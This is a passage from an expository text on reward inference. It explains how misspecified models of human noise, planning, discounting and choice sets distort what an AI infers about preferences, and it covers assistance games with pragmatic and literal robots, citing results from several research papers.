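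This is only true with plenty of data. An AI that assumes β is 3 expects almost no slips, so a single cup of coffee would raise its confidence from 0.5 to 0.998. Someone with a β of 1 takes the wrong drink about one time in eight, so the AI could easily start out nearly certain of the wrong answer.

A single β also describes learners badly, since their mistakes become rarer with practice. In the example with the swapped tins, the person learns from the first sip of coffee that the label is wrong, and from then on their choices are good evidence of their taste. The two-stage method for Lunar Lander assumes that the player's beliefs stay the same throughout, so it does not account for this kind of change.

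Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, simulated people learning the game Lunar Lander by stopping an artificial player's training at various points. An AI then tried to infer the landing pad's location from each learner's play, assuming the learner was a near-expert. Its error rose less than proportionally with the difference between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, without any sudden collapse in the inference.

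### Which departures are harmless

These examples show that particular mistakes can matter, but not how much error a method tolerates in general. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three most common behavioural models. They assume unlimited data, so the AI knows exactly how the person behaves and can only go wrong in interpreting that behaviour. To pass their weaker test, the inferred reward function must have the same best policies as the true one. To pass the stricter test, it must rank all policies in the same order as the true one.

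| What the AI assumes about the person | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole order unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None; the order is uncertain even if the assumption is true |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any pattern of slips, as long as the best action is still the most frequent and every action has some chance | A wrong β |
| Maximises reward while keeping actions as random as possible (maximum causal entropy) | A wrong weight on randomness, and some others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong weight on randomness |

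The Boltzmann model can identify a person's favourite option even when it misdescribes their mistakes. Suppose someone likes tea best, then coffee, then water, but picks tea 70% of the time, coffee 5%, and water 25% because the water jug is closest. These slips don't fit the Boltzmann rule at all, but an AI that assumes they do still correctly concludes that tea is the favourite. It also wrongly concludes that the person prefers water to coffee, and it will act on this when the tea runs out. So a crude model of error may be enough for an assistant that only ever has to supply a person's first choice, but one that has to find substitutes needs a better model.

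The guarantee for first choices covers only people whose most frequent action is the best one for them. Alice fails this condition on each of the first eight days. The guarantee also requires the AI to have the right discount factor and the right dynamics, meaning the rules for what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate proved that for nearly every plausible behavioural model, any error in either removes the guarantee. They added that a small error would presumably still produce a reward function similar to the true one, but left the question for later work.

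### How a tiny error can become a large one

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two reward functions picked at random are about 0.5 apart. If the AI is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor, or about how actions change the environment, none of the three standard models of how behavior depends on reward can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one, which is hardly better than choosing a reward function at random.

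In an earlier example, a person gains 5 for putting on a coat and loses 5 at the next step whatever they do, so the two cancel. With discounting, they cancel only if the later loss equals the gain divided by the discount factor. Suppose the AI assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and considers the hypothesis that someone gains 900 for putting on a coat and loses 1,000 at the next step. Since 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, this hypothesis predicts exactly the same behaviour as no coat reward, and the AI has no reason to reject it.

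But if the person's discount factor is really 0.91, the later loss counts for 910 and the coat's net value is −10, a loss five times the difference between tea and coffee. An AI that adopted the hypothesis and later learned the correct discount factor would try to keep the person from wearing coats. With larger numbers, a smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

For dynamics, Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid, which works like an icy yard. Someone who steps right slides straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 3 for sliding straight right and 0 for either diagonal. Another gives −3 for sliding straight right and 3 for either diagonal. Both reverse their signs for movements to the left. On ice, both give an average reward of 1 for stepping right, so an observer can't tell from someone's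 behaviour which one they have. On dry ground, where people move in the direction they step, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left. An AI that wrongly thinks the yard is dry sees someone step right and infers that they like going right. If their true reward function is the second, the AI will take them in the wrong direction once the ice melts.

The 2024 paper also shows that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann rule, is safe against small errors in the observed behaviour. Someone who prefers tea by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers coffee by 0.01 takes tea 49.75% of the time, so a slight error in the record could make one preference look like its opposite. Skalse and Abate don't find this example very worrying, since such faint preferences should be rare. But they prove that requiring reward functions to be larger doesn't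 remove the problem, because a reward function can contain big numbers that nearly all cancel, as with the coat, and still express only a faint preference.

All these results describe the worst case. They show that a bad reward function fits the evidence, but not that a sensible algorithm would choose it. Few people would believe that someone secretly gains 900 from a coat. An AI could rule out such hypotheses by considering only reward functions that are simple or that depend on a few features of the situation. Skalse and Abate accept that this might restore the guarantee, but note that the person's true reward function has to be among those that remain. In one extreme case, where the person is rewarded for only a single event, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best.

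### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they also begin with a bad case. Suppose an AI infers how strong someone likes their tea from the setting they choose on a continuous dial from 0 to 1. The person likes weak tea and behaves almost exactly as the AI's model predicts, except that they are irresistibly drawn to settings around 1, in a region so narrow that the model is still nearly perfect by the usual measures. But if the AI's only observation is a choice of 1, it will infer that the person likes very strong tea.

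Their theorem extends this to any task with continuous actions and any set of observations. However small the permitted error in the model, some possible person fits within it and makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half its largest possible value. The error can therefore grow without limit only if the AI puts no limit on the rewards it considers. Hong and colleagues consider a person like this unlikely, because the person's oddities must coincide exactly with the actions the AI happened to record. For example, someone who can't resist a setting of 1 would have to be indifferent to 0.999.

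They then prove that under certain conditions the error has an upper limit:

average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how badly the AI's model predicts the person's choices, averaged over the situations the person encounters. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals zero when the predicted and actual probabilities match. If D falls to a quarter of its value, the limit on the error halves.

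The first condition is that only one reward function fits the person's behaviour best, which assumes away the unidentifiability described in the previous section. The second condition, strong log-concavity, is the source of c. If the probability of an action is plotted on a logarithmic scale against the reward, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least c. An action therefore can't become less likely as a reward rises and then more likely again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition, in which going up is best if a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

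The person with a β of 0.69 illustrates the limit. The unknown reward is the value of tea minus the value of coffee, and it lies between −2 and 2. The model predicts tea 88% of the time and the person takes it 80% of the time, so D is about 0.027. In this range c is about 0.077, so the squared error is at most about 0.7. The actual error is 2 − 1.39 = 0.61, or 0.38 when squared.

The value of c matters as much as the quality of the model. If behaviour hardly changes with the reward, c is close to zero and the limit is too high to be useful. This is probably true of the 99 boring days, since a person who enjoys the task and a person who wants the goal would act in nearly the same way.

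Hong and colleagues also derive limits on D for people with wrong beliefs about dynamics and for people who are too short-sighted. Both limits are proportional to the size of the mistake, but the multipliers are very large when people plan far ahead. In their experimental grid worlds, which had five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier for wrong dynamics is 100,000, so the limit guarantees almost nothing about the size of the error.

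The experiments are more informative about size. In three small grid worlds, an artificial walker could head past squares of lava to a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a closer stop worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some walkers underestimated that chance and took the dangerous route more readily. An AI that assumes they know the risk will tend to infer a stronger desire for the goal. Others were short-sighted and settled for the closer stop, which looks like a weaker desire. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with D. It followed the change in behaviour more closely than the size of the false belief, so a large misconception may be harmless if it rarely affects what someone does.

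To study real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them as a group. The players failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers first gave the AI a model of a near-optimal player, then made that model more like the imitation in steps. With each step, the AI estimated the landing pad's location more accurately.

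Skalse and Abate criticise the theory behind this on three grounds. More than one reward function usually fits the data. Nobody has shown that strong log-concavity is typical. And the numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor measure of error, because a change from +0.01 to −0.01 is tiny but reverses the preference. By their measure, which ignores scale, the person with a β of 0.69 causes no error.

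The two sets of results are compatible. In all of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the AI had to infer a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. With a single number, rewards can't cancel each other as they do for the coat, and this cancelling is what corrupts the inference in Skalse and Abate's proofs. A roughly correct model of a person seems to be enough for an AI that has one well-defined thing to learn about them. It is unclear how far this extends to an AI that has to learn many things at once, because the experiments didn't test it.

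### Which omissions do the most harm

No study has compared all these features on the same task. The following order, from most to least harmful to leave out, is an inference from the results above.

1. **What the person believes and knows.** A false belief can reverse the inferred preference after one observation, and more observations of the same kind strengthen the error. Standard IRL failed on simulated users with wrong beliefs, and even a slight error about dynamics removes the worst-case guarantee.
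2. **How far ahead they plan.** An AI that misses a long-term goal can take the means for the end. High predictive accuracy gives no warning of this, and more data doesn't help if the payoff is never in the record.
3. **How they discount the future.** The AI was confidently wrong about Alice for days, but her last action undid the damage, and it would have been enough to allow for procrastination from the start. In the worst case, a wrong discount factor is as bad as wrong dynamics, so this could belong in second place for an AI that considers very complicated reward functions.
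4. **Whether they are still learning.** The errors can be large at first, but they shrink as the person improves, and later behaviour corrects the earlier impression.
5. **How noisy they are.** With enough data, a wrong β changes how strong the preferences seem and leaves their order alone. It matters most in the first few observations, when an AI that expects too few slips can become certain too soon.

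## What the person could have done instead

A choice is evidence only against the options the person turned down. In the original drinks example, the AI's belief that someone prefers tea rose from 0.5 to 0.88 because they took tea when they could have had coffee. Now suppose the coffee has run out. A person who prefers tea takes tea with probability 1, and so does a person who prefers coffee:

P(prefers tea | took tea) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

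The AI learns nothing from this cup. But an AI that hasn't noticed the empty jar does the old calculation and raises its confidence to 0.88. If the shop has no coffee either, its confidence will reach 0.98 after the second cup, and by the end of the week it will be almost certain of something it has no evidence for.

The AI doesn't have to know for sure what was in the jar. If it thinks there was an even chance of coffee, it expects a tea lover to take tea with probability 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.94 and a coffee lover to take it with probability 0.56. Seeing the person take one cup of tea then raises its belief that they are a tea lover to 0.63.

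The options a person had, or believed they had, make up their choice set. The Boltzmann rule turns exponentials into probabilities by dividing each one by their sum over this set. Two AIs can agree on β, the possible values of each drink and what the person took, and still reach different conclusions because they summed over different options.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* applies this idea to nearly everything a person might do around a robot. It needs two things for each kind of behaviour: the choice set, and a rule ψ that links each option to what the robot would then do. The probability that the person picks option c is

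P(c) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

where r is the reward function. The rule ψ is necessary because a reward function scores outcomes, and a sentence or a press of a button isn't an outcome.

| What the person does | What they chose from | What the option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two plans | The two plans | The plan itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way they could have done it | The demonstration itself |
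| Pushes a robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The planned movement, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the AI off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping where it is, or finishing its plan |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they could have given | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Praises or scolds | Praise or scolding | What the AI did, or what the person had expected it to do |

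Suppose an AI assistant is carrying coffee to someone, who switches the assistant off in the hallway. The person chose between getting the coffee and having the assistant stop in the hallway, so the assistant can infer that they would rather not have the coffee. It can't infer anything about tea, because it wouldn't have brought tea if the person had left it on. But if the assistant also accepts spoken corrections, the person could have said "tea instead". Switching it off is then some evidence that they don't want tea either.

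The paper calls the choice between kinds of feedback the meta-choice. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, a person could either correct a robot's route or switch it off. When the robot also considered the kind of feedback the person hadn't used, it ruled out more reward functions and later chose better routes. This worked only if the person had some reason for choosing one kind over the other. When the person picked at random, a robot that treated the choice as informative did much worse. Real people who hit the off switch in a panic may be closer to choosing at random.

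When an AI asks someone to compare two plans, it knows the options because it supplied them, but when someone demonstrates a task, it has to guess what the other options were. A demonstration has the advantage of being evidence against a huge number of alternatives at once. In the paper's grid-world experiments, demonstrations were the better source early on, and comparisons later became more useful for settling details. But a demonstration is informative only to the extent that the AI is right about what the person could have done instead.

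### Which errors about the options do damage

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) classifies the ways an AI can be wrong about which options a person had. The AI can leave out options the person had, add options the person lacked, or do both. The paper also separates cases by whether the best option, among those the person had and those the AI assumed, was really open to the person. It leaves out cases in which the person does something the AI thought impossible, since the AI would then notice its mistake and could fall back on some safe behaviour.

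They tested each kind of error in four simulated 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal worth 2. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in their choice set. The robot was given the value of the goal but had to infer how much the person minded lava and taking longer. The loss in the table is how much less reward the robot got than one that made the same inference from the correct choice set. Each average covers 24 trials.

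| Options the robot assumed | Best option open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Some real options left out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra options added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some left out, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra options added | No | 0.228 |
| Some left out, others added | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so the robot usually did no worse than it would have with the correct set. A few very large losses produced the high average in the last row. The largest was 24.7, compared with 1.6 when the robot added a better option but left nothing out.

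The drinks can show what goes wrong in these disasters. Suppose someone values coffee at 2, tea at 1 and water at 0. The coffee has run out, so they choose between tea and water, and take tea. The AI is considering this ranking and its exact reverse, with even odds and β = 1:

- If it knows the options were tea and water, its belief in the true ranking rises to 0.73.
- If it thinks coffee was available too, tea is in the middle of both rankings and its belief stays at 0.5.
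- If it thinks the options were tea and coffee, its belief falls to 0.27.

In the last case the AI thinks the person rejected their favourite drink and doesn't know they rejected their least favourite. To the AI, their choice looks like the worst available, so it updates towards the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in the grids. A person whose only routes were long and full of lava picked the least bad one, and a robot that considered only better alternatives inferred that the person liked lava and long walks.

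Assuming the wrong choice set can also help the AI. If a tea lover takes tea because the coffee has run out, an AI that thinks there was coffee becomes more confident that the person prefers tea, which is true. This is why adding options that the person would have rejected anyway gives a loss of −0.04, which is a gain. Leaving out those options has the opposite effect, because swapping the real and assumed sets turns a gain into an equal loss. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is exactly zero if the person would choose the same thing from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one.

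### Too many options or too few

An AI will often be unsure of the choice set. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it assume a large one, because this makes the disastrous combination less likely. In the drinks example, adding water to the AI's assumed set of tea and coffee would bring its belief back from 0.27 to 0.5.

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) recommends the opposite. In its example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but controls the arm so badly that they can't avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee. The robot will conclude that they wanted to spill it if it assumes they could have made any movement the arm allows. Comparing their attempt only with clumsier ones lets the robot recognize that they kept the cup as upright as they could.

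If a person always picks the best option available, a robot that assumes they have too many options can provably become certain of the wrong reward function. A robot that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing. Waiting for people to reveal their limits doesn't work well, because people who are trying to teach a task rarely demonstrate their worst options. With β = 5 and only two possible demonstrations, tilting the cup or turning it over, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse one in 50 attempts.

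Their robot therefore generates its own alternatives by adding small errors to each demonstration, or by working out what would have happened with fewer or less varied joystick movements. Ten students tried it on three tasks designed to be hard to demonstrate. It inferred the intended goals more accurately than a robot that assumed any movement was possible, and the students preferred it to that robot. The study was small, but unlike the grid experiments, it used real people.

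The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Both papers find serious harm when an AI assumes someone had a better option than they really did. Jonnavittula and Losey avoid this by leaving out such options. Freedman and colleagues favour a larger set, which limits the harm by including worse options. An AI could follow both recommendations by including worse options that the person could easily have chosen and being cautious about assuming they could have done better.

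The papers disagree about how assuming the person had extra options affects a robot's confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey show that it makes the robot overconfident, as with the empty coffee jar, while Freedman and colleagues report that it tended to make their robots underconfident. Freedman and colleagues' simulated robots allowed for mistakes in the person's choices, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey's proof assumes the person chooses perfectly, but it isn't clear that this accounts for the difference.

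### Changing the options to learn more

An AI that can alter a person's options doesn't have to wait for an informative choice. In the earlier example, a person drank water 25% of the time because the jug was closest, and the AI thought they preferred water to coffee. If the AI moves the jug to the far side of the kitchen and the person stops drinking water, it learns that they drank it because the jug was close.

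Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) studied this in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, using a simulated person and an AI that shared a cart in a 7-by-7 maze. The maze held three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, and only the person knew where they were. The person steered, and at each step the AI could unlock two of the four locked doors around the cart. The AI committed to a plan for the doors at the start of each round, and the person saw it before choosing a route. In effect, the AI designed a new maze each round and watched where the person went.

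After a few rounds, the AI cooperated much better than one that had observed the person's response to a single door plan. This was also true when the person made Boltzmann-style mistakes and the AI saw only individual routes. Watching more routes through the same maze helped a little, but new mazes helped far more.

In theory, watching the person in one well-chosen maze can be enough to reveal their reward function, provided they always act optimally, the AI sees everything they would do, and it can make any action lead anywhere. The only other functions that fit are rescaled or shifted versions of the true one and the constant functions, which fit any behaviour. Kleine Büning and colleagues call the power to create any environment a very strong assumption. The right maze also depends on the reward function the AI is trying to find, so the AI must already have a guess, which it can then check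 in one round.

A follow-up paper, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), gives a rule for choosing the next maze. The AI picks the maze where it expects its best current plan to fall furthest short of what it could achieve if it knew the reward function. This rules out mazes nobody can solve, since every plan does equally badly in them.

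In one test, a simulated expert walked to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, the AI could discover only the nearest goal. With three mazes chosen by the rule and two walks through each, the AI found all three goals and the strips of lava. Three random mazes weren't enough, partly because some had no route to a goal.

The advantage was less consistent in harder tasks. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100, an AI trained on chosen versions of a larger, continuous maze scored 71 in new versions, compared with 53 after training on random versions and 52 after training on a single one. In two of three simulated robot-movement tasks, random variation did slightly better than the rule in new conditions. Both methods beat the same kind of reward learning from a single environment in all of these tasks. But in the third movement task, which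 used a swimmer, programs that simply imitated the expert in a single environment did better than both methods.

### Options the person never considered

Even an AI that controls the doors knows only which routes are open, not which ones the person has noticed. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper bag with more peanuts is on the same shelf, but the shopper doesn't notice it because its packaging is dull. An AI that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer a preference for flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

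Unlike the people with false beliefs discussed earlier, the shopper has no view of the cheaper bag. The inference should therefore treat the bag as if it had been out of stock.

People also ignore options out of habit. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues simulated someone who considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so overlooked one that avoided the lava. The robot assumed they had considered and rejected it. Because of this one mistake, the robot lost 0.666, about a third of the goal's value.

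An AI might predict what people overlook. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) models a driver who plans using only some of the objects on the road. The driver tends to attend to an object if ignoring it would lead to a worse plan, but attending to each object takes effort, and habit also biases what the driver notices. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may pay little attention to ice. In the simulation, a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses one patch and avoids another, while a driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars. An AI that assumes the driver saw the ice could wrongly conclude that the driver doesn't mind crashing.

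Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and estimated the biases from 125 journeys each. They recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that drivers usually attend to parked cars whatever their habits, which leaves little evidence of the habit. The method also requires knowing what the driver wants, so it can't separate inattention from indifference when both are unknown.

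Freedman and colleagues suggest that an AI could look for choices that seem implausible given the options it assumes the person had, and check those options with the person. It could ask the shopper whether they saw the other bag of peanuts, even before it has a theory of what they notice in shops.

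## Assistance games, where person and AI act together

So far, the person has mostly acted as if the AI weren't there. But someone who knows that an assistant is watching may hold up the tea tin, point at it, or leave the kettle for the assistant to fill. These actions make little sense if the AI assumes the person is making tea in the quickest way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that explaining the steps of making coffee to a robot and showing it where the spare coffee is would teach it better than efficiently making a cup while it watches. They designed the assistance game to allow for this kind of behaviour, and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

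### The rules of the game

An assistance game has seven parts:

- S, the situations that can arise, such as what is on the kitchen counter
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the person and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next situation after both have acted
- Θ, the possible goals, of which the person has one, θ
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward both players get if the goal is θ
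- P₀, the odds of each starting situation and goal, which both players know
- γ, the discount factor

At the start, the person learns θ and the robot doesn't. At every step, both see the situation, act, and see what the other did. They get the same reward, but the robot can't use it to infer θ, because its policy depends only on past situations and actions. Both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, although the rules don't explicitly call for either.

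Each player's best policy depends on the other's, which makes the best pair of policies hard to find. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the problem is equivalent to one faced by a single coordinator, who writes instructions for both players before the person learns θ. The coordinator needs to track only the situation and the robot's current belief about θ. But nobody can program a real person to follow a coordinator's instructions, as the researchers acknowledge.

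A more practical approach takes the person's policy as given and looks for the robot's best reply. Let π_H(a_H | s, θ) be the probability that a person with goal θ takes action a_H in situation s. From the robot's side, the person is now part of the environment, like a lift with a hidden setting:

P(s′ | s, a_R, θ) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

Summing over everything the person might do leaves a problem for one agent that can't see the whole situation, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits this reduction to a 2020 paper by Shah, Freire and others.

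After each action, the robot updates its belief b about the goal:

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) b(θ)

This is Bayes' rule again, and the 0.88 and 0.12 of the tea example are two values of π_H, the likelihood of each action given the goal. The robot uses π_H both to learn from what the person has just done and to predict what they will do next. Its only other assumptions about the person are the starting odds in P₀.

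### Teaching through actions

A fixed policy can't describe someone who adapts to the robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show why people would adapt. A person who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If they ignore the robot, they make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to ignore it concludes only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their items are worth 1.00, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Someone who takes the robot into account will make one of each whenever θ is between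 about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas someone acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

A robot that assumes people are simply doing the task gives them a reason to act differently. A pedagogic human acts partly to inform the robot, while a literal human acts only to get the task done. A literal robot interprets every action as simply doing the task, while a pragmatic robot interprets actions as meant to inform it.

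Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, build a pragmatic robot by changing the Boltzmann rule:

P(a_H) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ))

Q is the total reward the person and robot can expect, and it now depends on b_R, the robot's belief about the goal. The model of the person must therefore also include what the person thinks the robot currently believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that people can work out the robot's belief from its behaviour, and treat people's errors as noise.

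In a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup and the robot thinks they want salad. Both can chop, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. On the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot assumes the person is acting as if it already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out what they want. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it makes soup.

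With four recipes and a β of 5, a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic human cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a literal human. At a β of 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, because signals help little when the person often sends the wrong one. In both pairings the robot was right about which kind of human it was working with, so the comparison doesn't show how much the success rate would fall if it were wrong.

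Several codes can also be equally good. If a robot offers a red and a blue button, pressing blue could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", and either works as long as the person and the robot use the same code. People usually settle on the obvious one, and Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to do this too.

### Steering a robot that starts out wrong

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a case in which a literal robot can't be corrected in time. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. One block already stands on top of another, and each player has one block left to place. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, and it doesn't matter who places which. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

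Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. A literal robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants A would put their block at the side. Someone who wants B could start with either position, so they would choose the side half the time. If the person puts their block at the side, the robot calculates

P(A | side) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33.

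The robot still treats B as more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person had started on top, the robot would have treated B as certain and completed it from the side. Either move by the person leads to the wrong shape.

For a starting belief b in shape A, the belief after a block at the side is 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third. A literal robot with more than two-thirds belief in the wrong shape therefore builds that shape, whatever the person does. Being more careful wouldn't help the person, because the calculation already assumes they make no mistakes. In a longer task they might correct the robot later, but here the building is finished.

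A pragmatic robot assumes that the person has thought about how a literal robot would respond, and that the literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the literal robot's β is 1. If the person places a block at the side, the literal robot also places its block at the side 34% of the time. If the person places a block on top, the literal robot is certain that the person wants B and places its own block correctly for B 88% of the time. A person who wants B can then expect 1.76 points from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side. A person who wants A can expect 0.68 points from starting at the side and −0.24 from starting on top.

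If people always take the better option, a block at the side means A and a block on top means B. The pragmatic robot becomes certain of A as soon as it sees a block at the side, even if it initially thought A very unlikely. A person who wants B loses nothing by putting the block on top, since either position suits B equally well. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in any game where every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it.

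The proof also assumes that people never miss a small difference in value, such as the 0.44 points between 1.76 and 1.32. A pragmatic robot that assumed a β of 1 for the person would raise its belief in A only from 0.20 to 0.31, and would still build B. With a β of 3, its belief would reach 0.53, barely enough for it to build A. Even in this tiny task, the robot has to assume that the person is fairly reliable.

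### When the person isn't teaching

A pragmatic robot can also be wrong about whether the person is teaching at all. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is safer, reading a teacher literally or reading a signal into ordinary behaviour. They prove a ranking that holds in any game where both players get the same reward:

1. pragmatic robot with a pedagogic human
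2. literal robot with a pedagogic human
3. literal robot with a literal human
4. pragmatic robot with a literal human

Each pair does at least as well as the one below it, and the proof has three steps. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, because that is the purpose of their teaching, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth.

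The blocks show the size of the difference. Suppose that people want shape A one time in five, as the robot believes, and that nobody slips. Each pair then builds the right shape this often:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds B, so it is right whenever the human wants B. The pragmatic robot makes no mistakes with a pedagogic human. But a literal human who wants B puts the first block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then infers that the human wants A.

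Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on data from 60 people recruited online. In the original experiment, by Ho and others, participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others were told that a second person would see their route, use it in a different grid, and add to their bonus. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, a way of showing they were safe.

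Literal and pragmatic robots guessed from each route which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theory predicts, a pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than a literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one when people were trying to teach, though that difference could be due to chance. The pragmatic robot had been clearly better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

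One reason is that people vary. The teaching model fit only 70% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so the real participants must also have differed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

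A model that mixed teaching and plain behaviour predicted the participants' moves far better, yet a pragmatic robot that used it guessed the reward no more accurately. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a numerical example, adapted here to drinks. Over nine days, someone wants tea three times and coffee six times. When they want tea, they first reach for the teapot twice and a mug once. When they want coffee, they first reach for a mug twice and the grinder four times. In an accurate model, they reach for a mug a third of the time whichever drink they want, so an AI that starts each day with even odds learns nothing from seeing them do it. A model in which they reach for a mug two-thirds of the time when they want coffee predicts their actions less well, but it leads the AI to guess coffee when they reach for a mug, which is right on two of the three mug days. The AI guesses better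 because the error in this model happens to offset the error in the starting odds.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is wrong, and so gives them more control over the result. The blocks example supports part of this. With the pragmatic robot, the person can always get the shape they want by choosing the right first move, but with the literal robot no first move guarantees A. However, a literal human doesn't know which move to make and gets the wrong shape more often, as the table shows.

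The two results are therefore compatible. A literal robot is safer for people who won't think about how it interprets them, while a pragmatic robot is better for people who know its code, and perhaps for people who have time to learn it. Neither paper tests whether people learn it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac had no human participants, and the people in the 2016 experiment never saw how a robot interpreted their routes. Someone who gets shape A when they wanted B might decide that the robot is broken, or they might start on top the next time, and after a few attempts the pragmatic robot could be the better partner.

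### Building houses with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Before Laidlaw and colleagues' work, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, usually with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of the game Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and each position holds one of ten kinds of block, including air. That allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player scores 1 for each block placed or removed correctly and loses 1 for each mistake. The assistant needs almost no knowledge of the plan for some tasks, such as digging out the foundation, but needs a great deal to add the final decorations.

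A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and separates guessing the goal from deciding how to act. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the program uses both predictions to search through possible futures before it acts.

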